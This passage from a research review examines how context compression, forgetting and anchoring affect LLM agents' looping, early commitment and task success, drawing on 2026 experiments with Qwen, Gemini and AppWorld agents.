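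All these figures come from the same 300 tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. But compressed runs are longer, so the agent has more chances to loop. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the share of steps that were loops at each stage of a run.

| Steps into the run | Full history | Compression at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 6–10 | 6.8% | 22.3% |
| 11–15 | 11.3% | 32.8% |
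| 16–20 | 13.9% | 42.8% |

The agent with compressed history loops about as often as the agent with full history at first, but more often once there is a history to compress. The agent with full history also loops more as a run goes on, so compression doesn't explain the whole increase.

Larger Qwen models showed the same effect. The loop rate of Qwen3-32B rose from 26.0 to 38.5 per cent. Google's Gemini models summarised at 1,400 tokens. Over all 300 tasks, the loop rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21.3 to 34.3 per cent, or 1.6 times. Gemini 3.1 Flash went from 40.0 to 52.7 per cent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 34.0 to 36.0, which could easily be chance. The headline comparison for the Gemini models, in which 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often, is misleading because it sets all the full-history runs against only those compressed runs that grew long enough for compression to happen. Llama-3.1-8B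 looped in 44.0 per cent of runs with its full history and 43.7 per cent with compression, so forgetting doesn't seem to have caused its looping.

This strict definition leaves out near-duplicates, such as the same call with a small change to an argument. In Qwen3-8B's runs, compression raised loops from 6.6 to 24.8 per cent of all actions, while near-duplicates fell from 46.7 to 34.3 per cent. With the full history, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks that the agent solved, so many of them are probably useful probing.

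### Deleting one record

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents repeat a call because the record of it is missing. They stopped 300 histories after compression, just before the agent chose its next action, and made two versions of each. One version kept the agent's most recent call and its result, and the other left them out. The agent chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent of the time without it.

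The gap is very large, but the test makes forgetting look worse than it usually is. Deleting an agent's last action puts the agent back almost exactly where it was when it chose that action, so we should expect it to choose the same action again. A harder test used 150 points at which the agent had actually looped. It kept the context the same length and varied what the context contained about the earlier call.

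| What the context contained | Agent repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without the fact that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| Nothing about the call | 43.3% |

Agents repeat actions nearly three times as often when the record of those actions is cut from their history. Replacing the original text with a single line prevents almost as many repeats as keeping it in full, so an agent needs little text to avoid them. Keeping the result seems to matter more than mentioning the action. In a related test, a note that the agent had proposed a call but not run it made no difference, and the agent still made the call 74 per cent of the time. Adding what the call would return lowered this to 29 per cent.

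A record also loses influence as more text follows it. At another 150 looping points, the agent repeated a call 4.9 per cent of the time if it had only just made it, 16.5 per cent of the time at the later point where it had actually looped, and 53.3 per cent of the time with the record deleted. The record was unchanged between the first two measurements, but the agent's effective capacity didn't cover everything in view.

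### Repeats of calls still in view

With compression at 4,096 tokens, 25.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call whose original text was still in the context. Another 32.1 per cent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. With the full history in the context, 29.0 per cent of runs repeated a call, so compression barely changed how often the agent repeated calls that were still there in full, and the increase came from calls that had been summarised.

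The split between forgetting and carelessness is not exact. An agent may forget a search, repeat it, and then repeat it again while the second search is still visible. That run counts among the 25.2 per cent, although the repetition began with a lost record. Conversely, an agent may repeat a call that a summary still mentions, and that run counts among the 32.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested several summaries that listed what the agent had already tried, but none brought its loop rate close to the 29 per cent seen with the full history, which suggests that missing records are not the whole problem. The agent looped in 52.0 per cent of runs with a trace of every executed call, 54.0 per cent with a warning about past actions and 62.7 per cent with a ledger of actions already tried, compared with 57.3 per cent with ordinary summaries. They ran each list through the 300 tasks only once,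 so differences of a few points mean little. Retrieving old entries from an external memory did better, at 42.7 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped more with a structured trace than with any other method they tried on it.

This can be consistent with the finding that one line in a summary prevents most repeats, because a small chance of ignoring a record adds up over a run. If an agent has a 15 per cent chance of repeating a call at each opportunity, and has five opportunities per run, it will repeat at least one call in 56 per cent of runs. A ledger also contains many lines that don't matter for the next decision, while the experiment tested the one line that did.

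When an agent repeats a call, a duplicate blocker refuses to run it and returns the earlier result with a warning. This almost eliminated loops among the calls that ran, but the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker. It took about as many steps as before and solved 25.3 per cent of tasks instead of 25.1. The blocker may have prevented some useful checks, since about a tenth of the agent's actions were repeats that returned something new. Even so, the result suggests that many loops are a symptom of being stuck. Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them (85 per cent against 68), but blocking repeats doesn't help a stuck agent that has nothing better to try.

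### Training an agent on its own loops

Since better records helped so little, Chen and colleagues trained the model instead. They searched its runs for loops and paired each repeated call with the next action in the same run that was different and wasn't itself a loop. In the server example, the repeated search is paired with the later decision to mark the server as visited. Training then pushed the model to prefer the later action, given the history just before the loop. In Qwen3-8B, this made the repeated call much less likely and the later action slightly less likely too. The method doesn't need correct answers, and 83 per cent of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

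| Model, with compression | Runs with a loop, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Training restored most of the success rate that the two larger models had lost to compression, about 7 of 9 percentage points each. The smallest model mainly learned to stop sooner. At 250 points where it had looped before training, the trained model was no more likely to make the move that had ended the loop (19 per cent, compared with 21 per cent before training), but it submitted a final answer 24 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent.

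Stopping sooner didn't lower this model's success rate on the 164 tasks where the trained version answered within four steps on average. Both versions solved 30.1 per cent of these tasks, but the trained version took 2.7 steps and the original took 13. But an agent can also avoid loops by doing very little. Training with a higher learning rate reduced loops to 0.7 per cent of runs, and the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3 per cent.

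When the researchers deleted the record of a looping call, the trained 8B model repeated the call 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent before training. The model had no record to consult in either case, so training must have changed which calls it tends to make, and not only how carefully it reads its records.

### Budgets and success on AppWorld

Loops matter mainly if they stop agents from finishing their work. In August 2026, Min and colleagues, whose compression rule appeared earlier, measured task success on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things such as payments, messages and files. AppWorld keeps its data throughout a task, so an agent that has lost a phone number can look it up again. MiniMax-M3, a much more capable model than Qwen3-8B, both did the tasks and wrote the summaries.

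On 147 tasks, success fell as the token budget shrank. Truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did better only at the tightest budget, with 72.8 per cent against 42.2 per cent for truncation. If an agent can look things up again, keeping the last few steps word for word seems to work about as well as summarising everything.

That result didn't hold on the 168 tasks of the final test. At 4,096 tokens, the agent succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time with summaries and 63.7 per cent with truncation. With its full history, it succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time. Summaries did better than truncation overall because of the hard tasks, on which the agent succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time with summaries and 33.3 per cent with truncation. On easy tasks, truncation was slightly better, with 92.1 per cent against 87.7. A limit that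 leaves plenty of room for a short task may leave very little for a long one, so there's no single size at which truncation stops working.

### Just after a compression

Min and colleagues then tested how a summary affects the agent's next few decisions. They restored the apps to their state at each of 590 compressions and let copies of the agent continue for up to five actions. Some copies had the recent history word for word, while others had the new summary and only the latest exchange in its original form. On the first action, the copies with the summary made about 11 more errors and 3 more exact repeats per 100 actions. The difference in repeats grew on the second action, and both differences persisted through the fifth.

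This fits the prediction that repeats cluster after memory loss. The order also makes sense if the agent first acts as though it still has something, such as a login token, then gets an error and fetches it again. The agent repeats the lookup because it needs the token and the summary no longer contains it, whereas most theories of repetition concern dead ends.

By Min and colleagues' measure, the summary preserved about 40 per cent of the original text's influence on the agent's choices. They compared the agent's choices under different contexts with its choices under the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the latest stretch of history stayed in its original form, 0.233 when a summary replaced it and 0.289 when it was missing.

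Agents with summaries were also worse at recognising that they had finished. An AppWorld task ends when the agent declares it complete. Min and colleagues sampled ten next actions from each kind of context at the last decision before that declaration. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples with a summary, 66.6 per cent with the full history and 77.2 per cent with truncation. A truncated history contains less information than the full one, so missing facts can't be the only reason for the low rate with summaries. The summary's template includes a section headed "Next Steps", which may encourage the agent to keep working. Min and colleagues did not separate the possible causes.

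They also had a model rewrite the instruction for writing summaries, using pairs in which one summary had led to more errors and repeats than the other. Success at 4,096 tokens rose from 71.4 to 77.1 per cent. With another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, it rose from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 82.7 per cent for the full history. But the new instruction also contains advice about AppWorld, such as where to find a user's relatives and how to declare a task complete. Some of the improvement probably comes from this advice, which could also have helped an agent with its full history.

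### The same moment with and without the summary

Another study by the same group, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), followed each continuation to the end of the task. It used 82 AppWorld runs containing 197 compressions, made at a budget of 4,096 tokens. For each compression, the researchers restored the apps and ran nine copies of the agent with the text from just before it and nine with the summary. They turned off all later compression, so any consistent difference between the two groups came from that one summary.

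Of the 197 compressions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps, and three of those added more than ten. Forty-seven compressions lowered the agent's success rate, 11 of them by more than 50 percentage points. With nine copies in each group, even a task with a 50 per cent chance of success would show a drop that large by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time, or in about three of 197 cases, so most of the 11 large drops are probably not due to chance.

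The small increase in run length after compression is less general than Min and colleagues suggest. They report the same pattern in office work and simulated customer service, but compression lengthened the run in 109 of 211 office cases and 95 of 200 customer service cases. We would expect about half if compression had no effect on length. Severe harm was rare in both, as it was on AppWorld.

A run's final result is a poor guide to which compressions lowered the agent's chance of success. In the 15 AppWorld runs that failed, 43 of the 67 compressions made no difference to that chance. In the runs that succeeded, 27 compressions lowered it.

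In one case, a summary caused an agent to repeat work. The agent had to read an internet bill and send payment requests to the user's roommates. It had already read the documentation for logging in to two apps and searching contacts. The summary mentioned this but left out the exact commands. All the continuations succeeded, but those with the summary took 14 steps on average instead of 9, mostly because the agent opened the documentation again and logged in to the apps one at a time. When the researchers changed the instruction so that summaries kept the commands, the average fell to 10.7.

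In another case, memory loss made the run shorter, so a count of repeated or extra steps would miss the failure. The agent had to work out how much money the user had received from coworkers. Before the compression, it had found 36 payments totalling $1,676 but hadn't checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out the coworker condition and gave $1,676 as the answer. All three continuations from the original text checked the contacts and found the correct answer, $786, but two of the three from the summary submitted $1,676 immediately.

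Severe harm from compression also depends on luck. For seven compressions that had lowered success, Min and colleagues asked the same model to write new summaries from the same instruction. In three cases, the error didn't return.

This is why compression makes agents unreliable before it makes tasks impossible. On 90 AppWorld tasks, Min and colleagues found that as the budget shrank, the share of tasks an agent solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share it solved at least once. In the August study, the share of tasks MiniMax-M3 solved in both of two attempts fell from 77.4 per cent with the full history to 59.5 per cent with summaries, while the share it solved at least once fell from 94.0 to 83.3 per cent.

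Part of this gap is arithmetic. If an agent's chance of success on every task drops from 95 to 80 per cent, the share of tasks it solves in all three attempts drops from 86 to 51 per cent, while the share it solves at least once stays above 99 per cent. The finding still shows that a single successful run is weak evidence that a compression method is safe.

### What compression costs

Repeated work can cancel out the savings that compression is meant to bring. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models nearly 35,000 times on coding tasks under different methods of compression. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on command-line tasks, most methods used a quarter to two-fifths as many tokens as the uncompressed agent. Yet all 12 methods took longer, and 11 of them lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points.

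The choice of method mattered more on a set of software repairs. Clearing only the old tool results used 57 per cent of the tokens and 79 per cent of the time, with about the same success rate. Summarising the whole history used 59 per cent of the tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 points. An agent can usually reopen a file, so losing its contents does little harm if the agent still has a record of what it did and why.

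In the September study, compression didn't reliably save tokens once Min and colleagues counted the summariser's own tokens. Compared with no compression, their best method used about the same number of tokens on AppWorld, 15 to 19 per cent fewer on office tasks and about 12 per cent more on customer service.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model at Tencent to work in a computer terminal. In one round of training, the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents redid work they had finished, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

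This was an accident, not an experiment, and training was changing the model at the same time. Yang and colleagues point out that runs can also get longer because the agent is doing more useful work or because the reward encourages repetition. They recommend checking what agents remember before changing the reward. This is sensible because penalizing long runs would not fix broken summaries. The case also shows that the problem isn't confined to small models.

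### Missing records and unused records

The loop rates give a rough estimate of how much repetition comes from missing records. If compression adds loops without preventing any, the share of looping compressed runs that would also have looped with full history is the full-history rate divided by the compressed rate. This is 51 per cent for Qwen3-8B at 4,096 tokens, 62 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68 per cent for Qwen3-32B and nearly all for Llama-3.1-8B. Missing or incomplete records explain the rest. They also explain most of the repeated lookups just after a compression, when the agent needs something the summary left out.

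The other loops happen while the record of earlier calls is still in the agent's context. In some, the agent fails to use that record, as when it repeated a call more often just because more text had followed it. In others, the agent may take the failure into account but have nothing better to try. A loop rate doesn't distinguish the two kinds, but blocking duplicate calls didn't raise success, which suggests that the second kind is common, at least in a small model.

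The estimates come from agents with much tighter token budgets than normal. The Gemini models summarised at 1,400 tokens and the others at 4,096, while Anthropic's default is 150,000. The record-deletion experiments used only Qwen3-8B, which solves less than a third of its tasks even with its full history. The AppWorld studies used stronger models, but also with budgets of a few thousand tokens.

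However, compression in ordinary use can remove a similar proportion of the text. Satish and colleagues cite a study of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compression removed 72.8 per cent of the context. With a budget of 150,000 tokens, the remaining quarter is far longer than anything the agents in these experiments could see. A capable agent with that much room should lose fewer of the records it needs, but its context will also contain many more records that it could overlook.

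## Do agents commit early because they forget or because they remember?

Agents can commit early for either reason, but the evidence that forgetting causes it is thin. In several experiments, agents stuck to an approach while they could still see their full history, and some did better after researchers deleted that history. Other agents chose badly at the first step, when they had nothing to remember or forget. Committing early can also be a sensible way to save effort.

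### Restarting from the best attempt

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents programs to improve. The agent proposes a change, a separate program scores the result, and the agent tries again. Each proposal adds to the agent's session, the running conversation that contains all its earlier reasoning, and to its store of earlier versions of the program it is improving.

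On a task from a programming contest, progress had almost stopped after 30 proposals. Tan and colleagues then continued in two ways. Some agents kept their sessions and earlier versions. In the other runs, the harness deleted everything except the best program and its score, which it gave to fresh agents. Every agent made 30 more proposals.

| Set-up | Gain, continuing | Gain, restarting | Cost, continuing | Cost, restarting |
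|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that could read each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Restarting did better in all three set-ups and cost between half and two-thirds as much, because a short session leaves less to reread. Each gain is the average of only three runs, and the gains after a restart varied a lot, so the agreement across set-ups is more convincing than any single result.

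Over their first ten proposals, the fresh agents also made larger edits, changing a median of 40 lines at a time compared with 6 for the continuing agents, and wrote about three times as much reasoning. Both groups started from the same program, and the fresh agents improved it more, so it was not so close to perfect that only small edits made sense. The fresh agents' edits shrank again as their new sessions grew longer.

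On a second task, speeding up code for a simulated processor, agents that worked in one long session often stopped trying. They produced no new version in 532 of 763 turns, and they ended all but one of those turns by declaring a plateau. One agent declared that it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles but later got down to 1,644, and a team of agents that restarted three times reached 1,077. Another agent rejected a new design because of a faulty estimate. It corrected the estimate in a later turn, so it still had the evidence against its decision, but it again declined to try the design because it seemed complicated and risky.

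These results contradict the claim that more memory means less commitment. In the finite-memory model, an agent with more notes is less stubborn, but the model assumes that the agent uses its notes as well as possible. Such an agent can't do worse with more memory, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Tan and colleagues' agents did worse with more memory, so the model leaves out something important about how language models use their history.

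### What a restart removes

One explanation is anchoring, where seeing its own history draws an agent back to its earlier ideas. But a restart removes both the session and the earlier versions, so Tan and colleagues' experiment can't show which one held the agents back. A restart also shortens the text, which could improve the agent's effective capacity regardless of the text's content. And it repeats the full instructions, whereas a continuing agent gets only a short reminder each turn.

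*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) separated two of these by clearing the session but keeping all the files. It scaled scores on 11 tasks to a range of 0 to 1 and gave every method the same budget.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long session | 0.45 |
| Clearing the session periodically | 0.55 |
| Running several copies periodically and keeping the best | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

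Clearing the session therefore helps even when the earlier files remain, but not on every task. Over a larger set of 13 tasks, the combined method had the highest average on 12, while a single long run did better on a code-breaking task.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. The harness regularly compressed the agents' sessions, yet the agents still stayed close to their early ideas. A summary shortens the session but usually keeps its direction. This is only an observation of the agents' behavior, not a comparison of runs with and without compression.

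Clearing the session also lets an agent change direction, but doesn't make it likely to. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to place the programs on a map. On a shape-packing task, no single run took a step longer than 4.4 times the median after the first quarter of its budget. When four fresh copies took over one agent's files, one jumped 43 times the median step, to a different approach. The other three each moved no more than the median step. The files they inherited may have kept them where they were, or they may have had no better idea.

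Inherited work can cause problems for agents. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three models had to continue from earlier work on tasks that they had completed from a clean start. They failed between 62 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Part of this may be luck, because an agent that completed a task once might not complete it again even from a clean start.

A better test of anchoring would be to stop a run at a plateau and make three copies with the same files and instructions but different sessions. The first would keep the original session, and the second would get an equally long session from an unrelated task. The third would keep the scores and error messages from the original session but not the agent's comments about what was worth trying. If only the first copy makes small edits, the agent's comments are causing them. If the second does too, the length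 of the session is enough to explain them.

History can also help. In *LEAF* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled robots and failed its first attempt at 57 tasks. With its full history, including its reasoning and commands, it succeeded at 36 of them within two more attempts. With only a record of its observations, it succeeded at 29. That gap could be chance, but there is no sign that remembering did any harm. The result may differ from Tan and colleagues' because the robot agents had just failed outright and had a short history to learn from, while Tan and colleagues' agents had a working program and a long record of small changes.

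### Starting from the wrong belief

Anchoring should also depend on what an agent believes at the start. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEEPREWIND* with agents that search the web and write reports. They had a model rank five competing beliefs about each question, then started GPT-4o from either the most or the least plausible one. When it started from the most plausible belief, later evidence overturned 24.0 per cent of the conclusions it had accepted, compared with 46.4 per cent when it started from the least plausible.

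Some of that rise is to be expected, because an implausible belief is more likely to be wrong. But on one set of tasks, the agents' reports also contained fewer of the findings on a reference list, 12.9 per cent with the bad start compared with 17.5 per cent with the good one. The agents could search the same web in both cases, so the bad starting belief seems to have misdirected their searches.

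Planted evidence had a similar effect. When Abaskohi and colleagues began by giving the agents misleading evidence against a claim, only 38 per cent of runs avoided accepting it before finding independent support. The proposed remedy, DeepRewind, keeps a graph that links each conclusion to its evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model estimates how hard it would be to undo, and the software blocks the risky ones. If later evidence overturns an accepted conclusion, the software withdraws it and whatever depended on it.

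In 76 per cent of runs with DeepRewind, the agent resisted the misleading evidence. After the worst starting belief, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 46.4 to 20.2 per cent. The agents also found 17.9 per cent of the reference findings instead of 12.9, which a stricter filter on conclusions would not explain by itself. Since the agents did better when the software delayed or reversed their commitments, at least some of the original commitments were premature.

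### Bad choices at the first step

An agent's first decision is a useful test because the agent has no history of its own to forget or be anchored by. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The agents could see every possible move, and the network always contained a route to the answer.

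A greedy agent scores each possible move and takes the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues looked for traps, meaning first moves that score well but lead to a much longer route or to no answer.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Reached the answer after a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keeping the eight highest-scoring routes | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simulating two moves ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |

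Keeping more routes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose move A scores 0.9 and leads nowhere, while move B scores 0.6 and leads to the answer on the following move. The greedy agent takes A. An agent that keeps eight routes also keeps B, but if eight or more dead ends like A score higher than B, it drops B before finding out where it leads. An agent that simulates one more move sees the answer and chooses B.

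Looking ahead works only if the agent looks far enough. Wang and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent that looks *k* moves ahead in a task of *H* moves can miss

⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a 13-move task, an agent that looks two moves ahead can miss four rewards, and one that looks five moves ahead can still miss two.

Wang and colleagues also chose the first move for the agents. All the methods did equally well after a correct first move, and all failed after a trap. Wang and colleagues conclude that early short-sighted commitment is the main cause of failure in long tasks. The test shows that the first move matters a great deal here, but these tasks are short. Many need no more than four moves, so a correct first move leaves few chances to go wrong. Some of the traps also cut the agent off from the answer, which made failure certain.

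The experiment also imposed the greedy rule, so the results show how much choosing greedily hurts performance, but not how often a model would do it without the rule. Most of the analysis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In a simulated household, adding a full search procedure raised the success rate from 61.3 to 77.8 per cent, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent. Models may therefore learn to look ahead without a separate search program.

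### Returning to a dead end with the record in view

Newer models still make short-sighted choices in some puzzles. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on games played through screenshots and mouse clicks. In one game, the player frees boards by moving screws into a few empty holes. Filling the last hole without freeing a board makes the level impossible to complete, but the game doesn't indicate this.

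With one hole left, three-quarters of the moves by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models filled it and ended the level. For 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would free a board. So about half the time, the agent had thought about the consequences and got them wrong.

To test whether memory would help, Zhang and colleagues took 24 failed attempts, reset the board, and let the agent try again with its history cleared, kept in full, or replaced by its own summary. No retry solved the level, and 79 per cent ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt. Agents with the full history reached that dead end again at least as often as those without.

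Neither forgetting nor anchoring easily explains why the agents returned to the dead end, since keeping their full history didn't stop them and clearing it didn't help. The simplest explanation is that the same short-sighted judgment led to the same moves each time, although the summaries also gave missed clicks as the problem instead of the lack of empty holes.

On one level, a human player and GPT-6 Astra both reached a dead end at first by filling all four holes before removing a board. The human changed the opening moves and solved the level on the third attempt. In the version of the test that let it write code, Astra reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and solved the level on the eighth. This suggests that the human had learned something from the failure that the agent hadn't, though the comparison covers only one person on one level, and Astra solved more than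 90 per cent of the benchmark's objectives overall.

To test whether an agent chose short-sightedly, an experimenter could keep its history the same and give it a correct forecast of where each move leads. If the agent then avoids the dead end, its own forecasts were at fault. Telling agents the rules is a weaker form of help. A card explaining the rules raised the share of rules that GPT-5.6 Sol could state correctly from 43 to 88 per cent, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 per cent.

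### Settled but not necessarily wrong

All these explanations assume that we can tell when an agent has committed. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of commitment inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. They then compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, at the fourth step of each run. If the hidden states are similar in all ten runs of a question, the runs may have settled on the same course.

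Runs with more similar hidden states varied less in length (correlation −0.35), and the pattern also appeared in two other models. However, most of it seems to come from the runs having read the same things. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (correlation −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states predicted almost nothing. On hard questions there was no correlation.

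The measure also can't separate good commitments from bad ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Mehta and Datta conclude that the measure detects stability rather than error.

They also tried to cause commitment directly by telling the agent, at the third step, to commit to a strategy before continuing. The length of its runs then varied 28 per cent less than when it received an irrelevant instruction of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the instruction to commit and 90.2 per cent with the irrelevant one, so committing did no measurable harm. However, the agent was already correct about nine times in ten, so it may have had little to gain from waiting to commit.

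To show that a commitment is premature, an experimenter would need to wait until the runs have settled, give the agent evidence that it is wrong, and see whether it changes course. Mehta and Datta did not run this test, and they note that they never saw an agent reject a useful correction.

### When a long plan is worth the risk

Some early commitment is a reasonable way to save effort. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents look for a coin in a nine-room building. The agents knew which room the coin was in but not how the rooms connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they could see. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route, and replanned whenever a move failed. Some bold agents also received statistics about the buildings, such as room 2 being directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of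 them.

Nearly all the agents that wrote their own plans found the coin. The table gives averages over three models and 100 buildings.

| Agent | Calls to the model | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Bold, without statistics | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Whether an agent should plan boldly depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. With the statistics, a bold agent makes about 1.8 fewer calls than a cautious one but fails about 1.5 more times, so boldness is better if a failure does less harm than about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, it saves only 0.6 calls and fails 2.8 more times, so a failure would have to do less harm than about a fifth of a call. Bold planning is therefore reasonable for an agent that can undo a wrong click on a familiar website, but usually not for one that runs laboratory experiments.

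The comparison slightly favours bold agents because the cautious ones never received the statistics. A cautious agent that used the statistics only to choose which room to explore next might have needed fewer calls without failing more often.

Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts. An agent that has to guess whether two rooms connect should guess that they do if the chance is 86 per cent, but it should drop that guess if it sees otherwise. In another version of the task, the model wrote down a map and a separate program planned the route. With the statistics, Gemini 3 Flash's plans contradicted something it already knew 0.79 times per problem, compared with 0.47 times without them. It sometimes put back a connection that it had already seen was missing. The observation was still in its history, so lost evidence doesn't explain why it committed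 to the wrong map.

If an agent commits early as a sensible way to save effort, it should explore more when failures do more harm or calls take less effort. An experimenter can test this by changing those conditions. An agent that keeps planning boldly after failures become more harmful isn't saving effort sensibly. Huang and colleagues told each agent how boldly to plan, so their results show when boldness is worthwhile but not whether agents would choose it at the right times.

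### Lost reasons

An agent could also stick to a plan because it remembers the decision but has forgotten the reasons for it, though there is little direct evidence for this. In Min and colleagues' example of the payments from coworkers, a summary led agents to stop checking too soon, but the summary had left out part of the task rather than the reasons for a plan.

The restart experiments seem to count against the general explanation that agents stick to early decisions because they have lost the reasons for them. If that were right, fresh agents should have been the most reluctant to change an inherited program, since they didn't know why it was written that way, but they made the largest edits. This isn't a clean test, because they were told to improve the program and could see its score. An agent that finds a half-finished plan in a summary may trust it more readily than these agents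 trusted the program.

DeepRewind's results fit either explanation. DeepRewind delays commitments, which should reduce anchoring, but it also keeps the evidence for each conclusion, which should help an agent that would otherwise forget its reasons.

An experiment in *AgentRewind* (2026) could be adapted to separate the two explanations. In the original, an agent works until it has failed repeatedly, and two copies then continue from the same context and files. Both copies have a record of the failures, but only one can go back to an earlier point. To test the effect of losing reasons, both copies could instead receive the same unfinished plan, one with the original reason for it and the other with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Both would then receive a test result that undermines the reason. If the copy given the reason drops the plan more often, losing reasons makes agents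 keep plans for too long.

The experiment should vary whether the agent keeps its earlier conclusion separately from whether it keeps the evidence. If a summary contains only "the fault is in the payment code", the agent could anchor on that conclusion without having the test results it needs to reconsider it. Deleting the conclusion but keeping the test results might then work better than keeping or deleting both.

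## Does a larger context window remove the limit?

A larger window removes only part of the limit. The harness can keep more of the history intact, so the agent loses fewer records. But the model still has to pick out the relevant lines, combine them correctly and ignore the rest. Researchers can test this ability separately by keeping everything the model needs in the window and counting its mistakes. Several models fail such a test on texts of about 7,000 tokens, which fit easily in their windows.

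### A log that fits

In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models a log of numbered events and asked whether a software service could write to a particular resource at that moment. Some events grant, withdraw or reconfirm a service's access. Others change group membership, open or close a change window, or record routine operations that affect nothing. The offices that issue decisions have ranks, and a decision stands until it expires or an office of equal or higher rank changes it. The prompt includes these rules.

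The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order of two events. In both, an office grants access, but in one it then withdraws and reconfirms it, so the answer is yes, while in the other it reconfirms and then withdraws it, so the answer is no. A model that can't tell the two logs apart will be right half the time.

For comparison, the models also answered from the current state, a list of the permissions, group memberships and change windows that apply at the time of the question. The list doesn't state the answer, so the models still had to combine its entries. For the first two models in the table, the state came directly from the program that generated the logs. For the others, a smaller model read each log line and a program worked out the state from its output.

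| Model | 256 events: log | 256 events: state | 1,024 events: log | 1,024 events: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 85% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55% | 85% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 94% | 55% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 85% | 98% | 52% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 87% | 99% |

The smaller models could do the task, since Qwen2.5-14B was right 83 per cent of the time on logs of eight events. But they refused more requests as the logs grew. Microsoft's phi-4 refused 43 per cent of requests at 8 events and 94 per cent at 256. The smaller models did especially badly when an office had withdrawn access and then restored it. At 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused 11 of the 19 requests of this kind that it should have approved.

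Guo and Guo define a model's operational horizon as the shortest log on which it does at least ten percentage points better when given the state than when given the log. With the state, gpt-oss-120b did 4 points better at 256 events, 7 at 512 and 12 at 1,024. A second run at 1,024 events gave a 9-point difference, so the horizon is somewhere around that length. A log of 1,024 events takes about 23,000 tokens, far fewer than the 150,000 at which Anthropic's software starts compressing context by default.

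The horizon also depends on the task. On a second set of logs, about whether export shipments could leave a dock, gpt-oss-120b scored 98 per cent at 256 events but only 72 per cent at 1,024, compared with 100 per cent from the state. It was the strongest model that Guo and Guo tested in this way, and the best current models may handle much longer logs. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that sees the whole log in order has all the information it needs.

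### What the other lines cost

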